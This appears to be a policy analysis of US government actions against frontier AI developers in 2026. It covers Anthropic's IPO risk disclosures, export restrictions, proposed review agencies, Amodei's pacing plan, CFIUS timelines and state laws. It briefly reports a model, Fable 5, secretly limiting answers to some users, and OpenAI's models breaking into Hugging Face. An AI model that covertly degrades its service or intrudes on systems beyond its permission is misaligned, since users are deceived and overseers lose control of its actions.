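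"May" is weaker than Anthropic's claim to the D.C. Circuit in September that the designation had already cost it billions. A company selling shares has less reason than a litigant to exaggerate its losses. Customers who never signed a contract are also hard to count. Nvidia could give investors dollar figures for its lost China business in 2025 because it could add up unsold chips and cancelled shipments.

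Anthropic warned in its S-1, published on 26 October, that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also thought some customers might delay buying, decide against it or demand extra protection in their contracts. For instance, a customer might ask for a clause guaranteeing a refund if a federal order shut off a model. Anthropic would then have to pay refunds after a shutdown as well as losing sales.

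Anthropic also told investors that officials might treat it worse than its competitors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the forms this could take, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. The company mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and said its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. The filing does not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September.

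The warning about unequal treatment is more than boilerplate, because a federal judge had already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic. But it states only that the company might suffer and gives no estimate of how likely that is.

Other warnings concern events that had not yet happened. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), future orders or laws could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China, and China could retaliate by limiting access to American models. Anthropic also worried that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries would let competitors elsewhere grow faster. A strict law would carry that risk even if it were stable, so predictable policy alone would not remove it.

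Comparable disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, would help to separate Anthropic's own problems from the industry's. OpenAI said on 8 June that it had submitted a draft S-1, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, but the draft was confidential, so outsiders could not learn from it which federal actions OpenAI feared.

### Whether the government could take over Anthropic

Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks Anthropic may have left out the more specific danger that the government could seize control of the company for much less than it is worth.

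The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro starts with the example of a company that has 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, though shareholders might sue for more.

Anthropic's shares are harder to value. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. A trust holds another special class of share, which generally lets it choose a majority of the board. Neither kind of share carries any right to the company's profits. If the government took only these shares, a court would have to decide what control alone is worth, and might settle on a low figure.

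Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares in that case, but the government would run the company. There is no sign that officials are planning this. The administration has talked about taking a minority stake in AI companies with their consent, which is far less than seizing one. Even a very small risk of seizure may affect investment, because the loss could be so large. Higgs attributed this kind of fear to investors in the 1930s, but Anthropic's investors evidently felt it much less.

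### Delayed and staged releases

The two clear delays of 2026, to Anthropic's models and to GPT-5.6, each lasted less than three weeks. In late June Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, predicted that what he called a near-moratorium on releases would start "seriously impacting companies' bottom lines", PYMNTS reported. But Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the following quarter. Competition from a strong new OpenAI model was one reason it did not grow faster.

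Linthicum expected a "chilling effect" that would make OpenAI think twice before releasing its next model. He also thought that Anthropic and the administration would reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. The first reconciliation took more than two weeks, and in October Anthropic still described a second export order as possible.

The adviser who said that AI companies were "walking on eggshells" was speaking that same week in June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The remark was one unnamed person's impression, but the adviser works with major frontier developers and was in a good position to know how companies felt. By the autumn at least one company was less timid. Anthropic listed its disputes with the government in a public document, as securities law more or less required, and voluntarily added that it would keep speaking out on AI policy.

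Developers now give their strongest models to approved partners first, which may be a more lasting change. The government's 28 notices about trusted partners suggest that early access was no longer limited to GPT-5.6. Early access delays a launch by days or weeks and gives large, well-connected customers a head start over small ones. But developers also had their own reasons for it. Anthropic was already limiting access to its first Mythos model in April, before the government imposed any restrictions.

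### Lobbying and campaign money

In June, PYMNTS described the technology industry as having "bet heavily" on Trump and his initial hands-off approach to AI. The industry still faced the June restrictions. The largest relevant donation from a frontier developer's leadership was the $25 million that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave in 2025. It cannot have been a response to the disputes of 2026, though the couple may have hoped to avoid such disputes.

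Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and expected to continue, according to Stanciuc. Its spending reflected its long-held views on AI safety as well as its commercial interests, so it is poor evidence that erratic policy makes companies buy influence.

Studies of other industries find that companies facing more political risk lobby more, and the same is probably true of AI developers. But developers had many other reasons to spend money in Washington in 2026. Congress was considering chip controls and rules for frontier models, Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed a tax on data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed taking half the shares of the biggest AI companies. Some of these proposals would have worried developers even if government policy had been consistent.

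### Customers and second suppliers

The Pentagon changed its buying more than any other known customer. After it moved much of its AI work away from Claude, Roytburg reports, it announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". This policy is sensible, because depending on a single supplier for classified work was a weakness whoever the supplier was. The Pentagon might have adopted it without the dispute.

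Private companies had a similar reason to add suppliers after June, when a product they relied on disappeared within hours. Cost was an older reason. Axios reported on 2 June, ten days before Commerce's order, that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. Switching can be fairly easy, since Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several competing developers.

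Anthropic's remaining customers increased their spending by more than enough to offset any revenue lost from customers who left. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each spent more than $10 million. Net revenue retention, which measures how spending by existing customers has changed, was about 900 per cent, so on average they were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

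These figures don't rule out a move to several suppliers, because a customer can spend nine times as much with Anthropic and still give a growing share of its work to OpenAI or Google. If such a move is under way, it hurts Anthropic's ability to charge high prices more than it hurts total AI spending. It may also do some good, because customers with a second supplier would suffer less in the next shutdown, and officials would find it easier to restrict a dangerous model without disrupting hospitals or banks that use it.

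### Foreign reactions

In June, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly told other G7 leaders that the export ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Commerce's order had treated citizens of Canada, a close ally, the same way as citizens of China. Matthew Ferren, the former Pentagon strategist, argued in his Council on Foreign Relations article that allies would not adopt American AI if Washington kept restricting access without warning.

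Ferren thought Anthropic had damaged trust as well. On 11 June, the day before Commerce's order, the company apologised because Fable 5 had secretly limited its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the technology. A foreign government that lost confidence in Anthropic that week could have blamed either Washington or the company.

Carney's warning is good evidence that the order alarmed an ally, but much weaker evidence that Canada or anyone else bought less. Linthicum warned that foreign customers might gradually move to models made in their own countries, though he added that China has its own while Europe has "no real answer". A European country that distrusts American models may therefore have to choose between Chinese models and weaker local ones, and might consider both worse than the American ones.

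### How much of this policy caused

The ideal test would compare Anthropic with a similar company that the government left alone, but none exists. OpenAI had to hold back GPT-5.6, and the other large developers come under the same unpublished review framework. A comparison with OpenAI can at most show the effect of being treated worse than a rival, and the results are mixed. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value after the Pentagon's designation, then lost ground to it in the quarter after the June order, when OpenAI also had the better new product.

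Anthropic was a private company when the Pentagon and Commerce acted against it, so researchers had no daily share price with which to measure investors' response. The next dispute will be easier to study because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. If a court or agency decision surprises investors, researchers can compare Anthropic's share price with those of other AI companies over the following hours and roughly estimate what investors think the decision will cost the company.

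There is no sign so far that erratic policy reduced total investment in AI. Investment was rising so fast that the figures could fail to show a reduction, but a large one is unlikely because computing power was scarce. In the third quarter, developers wanted more machines than they could get on good terms, so if one had cut back out of fear of the government, another would probably have taken the capacity.

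There is better evidence that money moved between companies. Federal decisions directly shifted the Pentagon's spending from Anthropic to its competitors, and some defence contractors followed. Investors probably moved much less. Axios expected most large institutions to own shares in all the big AI companies, and such investors lose little when a customer moves from one company to another. Small companies are more exposed. A start-up like Legion LegalTech, which built its product on a single developer's models, could fail during a shutdown that barely affects Anthropic's revenue.

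Policy clearly affected timing, by two or three weeks in the public cases. The evidence that it delayed Anthropic's share sale is weaker. Axios wrote in June that the company could list as early as mid-August, and AllMind later considered late September possible. Anthropic listed in November. But Bloomberg had reported from the start that the sale might come in the autumn, and August is a quiet month for share sales.

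Policy may eventually have its largest effect on where customers take their business, but the evidence for that effect is also the weakest. A foreign ministry that decided in June 2026 to stop depending on American models may have to wait until its current contracts expire, and a government that wants its own model needs years to build one. Revenue by country over the next two or three years would be a much better guide than events in the first five months.

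## Whether new laws would make policy predictable

Anthropic told investors in October that restrictions like those in June could return. An official who wanted to reassure the company could only have promised that they wouldn't, and he or a successor could have broken that promise with little consequence. A statute might be more reliable, depending on how much it leaves for officials to decide.

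### Why governments break promises to investors

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a well-meaning government that picks the best policy at every moment can do worse than one that sticks to a rule. Patents were one of their examples. A government offers patents to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it. Inventors who expect the government to withdraw patent protection for this reason will invent less.

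A data centre raises the same difficulty. Suppose again that it costs 100 to build and will earn 150. A company will build it if it expects charges or restrictions to take away less than 50. But once the company has spent the money, it will keep the centre running even if the government takes 120, because earning 30 is better than earning nothing. A company that expects the government to do this will not build, so the government will collect nothing.

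Nvidia was in roughly this position in 2025. It had already made H20 chips that only Chinese customers wanted when Trump asked for a share of the sales, and it agreed to pay 15 per cent.

In Kydland and Prescott's model, a government changes course even when the facts stay the same. A law meant to prevent this should still let officials respond to new evidence, as they said they were doing in June 2026. But officials who only want a better bargain can also claim to have new evidence, so someone else must be able to check the claim.

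Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines to study how governments restrain themselves. The owners of a phone network can't move it, so they fear that a regulator will force prices down once they have built it. Levy and Spiller concluded that investors need limits on what the regulator may do, obstacles to changing those limits, and courts or similar bodies to enforce both. The best tool varies by country. Where one party controls both the cabinet and parliament, it can easily change a law, so a licence that courts enforce as a contract may protect investors better than a statute. American statutes are harder to change, because both chambers of Congress and usually the president must agree to repeal them.

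An executive order has no such protection. Biden required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump called this one of his predecessor's most "radical practices". Sixteen months later, the administration was reportedly building something very similar, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. A company that had disbanded its reporting team in January 2025 might have needed it again by the middle of 2026. The White House accord gives developers even less assurance, since it places no limits on officials.

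A statute can also fail to restrain officials. The Pentagon's designation and the June export order both relied on laws Congress had already passed. The D.C. Circuit read the first law broadly, and the second exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual court review. Another law like these would make it easier for officials to restrict models, and companies would be no better able to predict the restrictions.

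The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers a useful test for any proposal. Companies should be able to learn the rules and adjust to them in advance, and officials should act only where they have clear authority.

### A review agency with emergency powers

Rasser offers the most detailed plan for limiting officials. He wants Congress to create a body to evaluate models and a narrow legal power to act on its findings. Without that power, he argues, officials would use export controls again, and if they had the power but no evaluator, they could act on claims that nobody had checked.

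His agency would normally review a model over the 30 days before release, with outside experts validating the results. If a credible and urgent threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the specific claim. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to publish or deliver a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and the remedy would depend on what reviewers found:

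| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Narrower access, conditions on use and more logging |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required fixes |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order and a classified review |

In June, Anthropic would have put Amazon's discovery in the first row, and officials worried about Chinese intelligence would have put it in the last. Other developers would have known from the table what each placement meant for them, and the agency would have had to defend its choice in writing, although the table would not have settled the disagreement.

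Rasser expects critics to object that a compulsory review could slow the spread of American AI as much as sudden shutdowns do. He replies that the review would overlap with tests companies already run, and that a scheduled delay is a "known, priceable cost". He also expects certification to help sales abroad, just as a federal security standard helped cloud suppliers sell to American agencies. He argues that 72 hours is long enough because the agency would be checking one claim against earlier results, not evaluating a model from scratch.

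The agency's independence is harder to guarantee. Rasser proposes fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, but in recent years the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. He also wants the law to expire unless Congress renews it. This would check a captured or failing agency, but companies would face uncertainty as each expiry date approached.

Any licensing law would probably end up in court too. Mark and Scher (2025), who examined the constitutional limits on regulating AI, think that restricting the release of an open model or access to a hosted one would count as a prior restraint, a government barrier to speech before it happens. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, but officials have a better chance of defending one if the law makes them decide quickly and gives the company prompt access to a judge. Short deadlines may therefore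 be legally necessary as well as convenient. Mark and Scher also conclude that the authority must come from Congress. Legion LegalTech made a related point in June, citing the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great importance.

### Amodei's November plan

Amodei has more reason than most to want limits on officials, but his plan would mainly limit AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and powers to control the pace of development more generally.

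Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would also examine the models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use through a "well-defined administrative process" meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

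Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Companies could schedule around this more easily than any other part of the plan, although a regulator could lengthen the wait "substantially" and someone would have to define "significantly". A cap on each extension would help.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. He also considers the plan too weak. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates with wide uncertainty that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He would prefer an early pause and a negotiated slowdown with China. If he is right about the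 science, a law can specify who decides and by when, but companies will still have to guess what the decision will be.

Anthropic has started doing some of this voluntarily. It will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart. That gap is a good reason to expect companies to shorten voluntary waits under competitive pressure. A law would impose the same delay on every American developer, so none would fall behind another by being careful.

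Amodei accepts less certainty for AI companies on two points in return for more safety. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. A developer could therefore pass every federal test and still owe damages.

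### Bills and incident reporting

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Very few become law. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed just one enacted law, on sexual images published without consent.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). A bill for mandatory reviews failed in the Senate on 29 September, the day Trump announced the accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" that day but proposed no legislation.

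These proposals differ most in what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, would have CAISI block models with unacceptably high risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model, so companies have a firm date. But CAISI's small staff might miss many deadlines, and those models could then be released without a completed evaluation. If the law instead made companies wait for an answer, the staff shortage would delay releases indefinitely. Funding therefore matters to predictability under either design.

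Incident reporting is less controversial, but Warner would make it voluntary while Amodei would require it. The European Union already requires some reporting. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told both the European regulator and the public that its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

A federal duty to report flaws would make developers more candid only if they knew what officials would do with a report. In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports, and pilots who file promptly can usually avoid penalties for unintentional violations. Congress could similarly require officials to review a reported jailbreak by a deadline and bar them from restricting the model based on the report alone unless the danger is urgent. Developers would then have less reason to keep quiet about a flaw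 that nobody else has found.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs that large developers can absorb but makers of many small, specialised models can't.

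The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but about 0.02 per cent for one with Anthropic's May run rate of $47 billion. A size threshold would answer much of this objection. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June proposal covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Most of the specialised models Sacks is concerned about would be exempt.

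But VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that users can download and strip of safeguards. Exempting start-ups to protect them from heavy costs would leave those models unreviewed. A cheaper requirement for smaller companies, such as reporting incidents, might be a reasonable compromise.

People outside the White House share the suspicion. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues that big companies don't need to capture these rules because they originated them. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

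Rasser tries to build safeguards into the agency he proposes. Congress would fund it, so it would not depend on industry fees. Several competing evaluators would do the testing, the agency's staff would face limits on moving to companies they had reviewed, and the agency would have to publish unclassified findings. These safeguards would not stop large developers from lobbying while Congress wrote the law, which is when Carney thinks the damage happens. But they would make favouritism easier to detect afterwards than it was in June, when the decisions depended on unrecorded phone calls.

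### What a foreign-investment clock would have changed

The United States already has a security review that combines broad discretion and secrecy with firm deadlines. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses. The law does not define national security precisely, and it keeps companies' filings confidential.

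CFIUS has 45 days for a first review of a deal. If it still has concerns, it has 45 more days to investigate, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. CFIUS can suspend the deal in the meantime. After clearing a deal, it can normally reopen the case only if the companies gave false information or broke their commitments.

Applied to the order of 12 June, CFIUS's ordinary timetable and Rasser's would have worked like this:

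| | What happened | CFIUS timetable | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest restriction | Within hours | At once, if officials saw a risk | After a review of up to 72 hours |
| Last day for a final decision | None | 25 September | Mid-July |
| Explanation | A letter without specifics | Unclassified evidence, after a 2014 court ruling | A written determination |

Neither timetable would necessarily have ended the restrictions sooner, since Commerce lifted them after 18 days. A business such as Legion LegalTech would at least have known the longest it might have to wait. Under Rasser's plan, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online over the first weekend while experts checked Amazon's claim. If a foreign intelligence service was using the model, leaving it online could have been harmful.

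A rule like CFIUS's against reopening cases would have changed more. A written clearance with legal force would have settled whether officials had approved Fable 5 before its launch, and Commerce would have needed a recognised reason to overturn that clearance three days later. But an AI law would need an exception for serious new discoveries, because researchers may find a jailbreak after any release, whereas a foreign buyer's identity seldom changes after a sale. A loosely worded exception would bring back most of the uncertainty.

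The full timetable is also too slow for AI. Anthropic would have had to file by 24 February to be sure of an answer by its launch on 9 June. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 suits the industry much better.

Deadlines do not keep politics out of CFIUS reviews either. Companies can restart the clock by withdrawing a filing and submitting it again, as Nippon Steel did during its bid for US Steel. Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and Trump approved it that June after a new review, in return for the government's golden share. Courts also have little power to review a president's decision to block a deal. CFIUS makes the schedule predictable, but a company with a politically sensitive deal still cannot predict the outcome.

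### State laws and attempts to override them

States have settled some questions that Congress has not. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

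The different deadlines are inconvenient, but a company can meet them all by following the strictest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and foreign laws on frontier AI share several basic requirements, including a safety framework and a risk assessment. But these laws do not limit federal officials, so a developer that complied fully in California could still receive another letter from the Commerce Department.

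Attempts in Washington to override state AI laws, known as pre-emption, have made policy less settled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, although White House advisers and large technology companies supported the freeze, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* describes a compromise that would have shortened the freeze to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and people's likenesses, but collapsed when one of its two Republican sponsors withdrew.

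Trump then asked Congress to put a single federal standard in the defence bill. Republicans left it out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, and that December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply, even though a judge or a later Congress might cancel the requirements. A federal law could end this uncertainty by setting one national standard. If it blocked state laws without setting a standard, it would remove the only binding rules on frontier safety and leave the federal government with as much discretion as before.

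### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats plan bills on independent testing, companies' liability for harm and the cost of electricity for data centres. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that these are unlikely to become law while Trump is president, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Public opinion favours the Democrats' side. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 per cent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

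Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Chip controls could plausibly reach that threshold, since the House voted 369 to 22 to restrict foreign access to computing power. Mandatory testing has not had a comparable vote. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to a bill that has to pass each year, such as the defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

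Trump and the Democrats could also compromise, since he wants one national standard and they want compulsory testing. OpenAI supported the bipartisan talks that *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described in September. The easiest bill for Trump to sign would probably turn the accord's controls and audits into legal duties. It would clarify companies' obligations, but not when the government might restrict a model.

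Limits on officials are harder to enact, because Trump would have to sign away some of his own power or Congress would have to override his veto. Democrats have a political reason to impose such limits while he is in office, but may value them less if they expect to win the presidency in 2028. Congress could realistically add the limits to the next defence bill, but it usually finishes that bill in December, so developers may have to plan through 2027 under the powers that officials used in June 2026.
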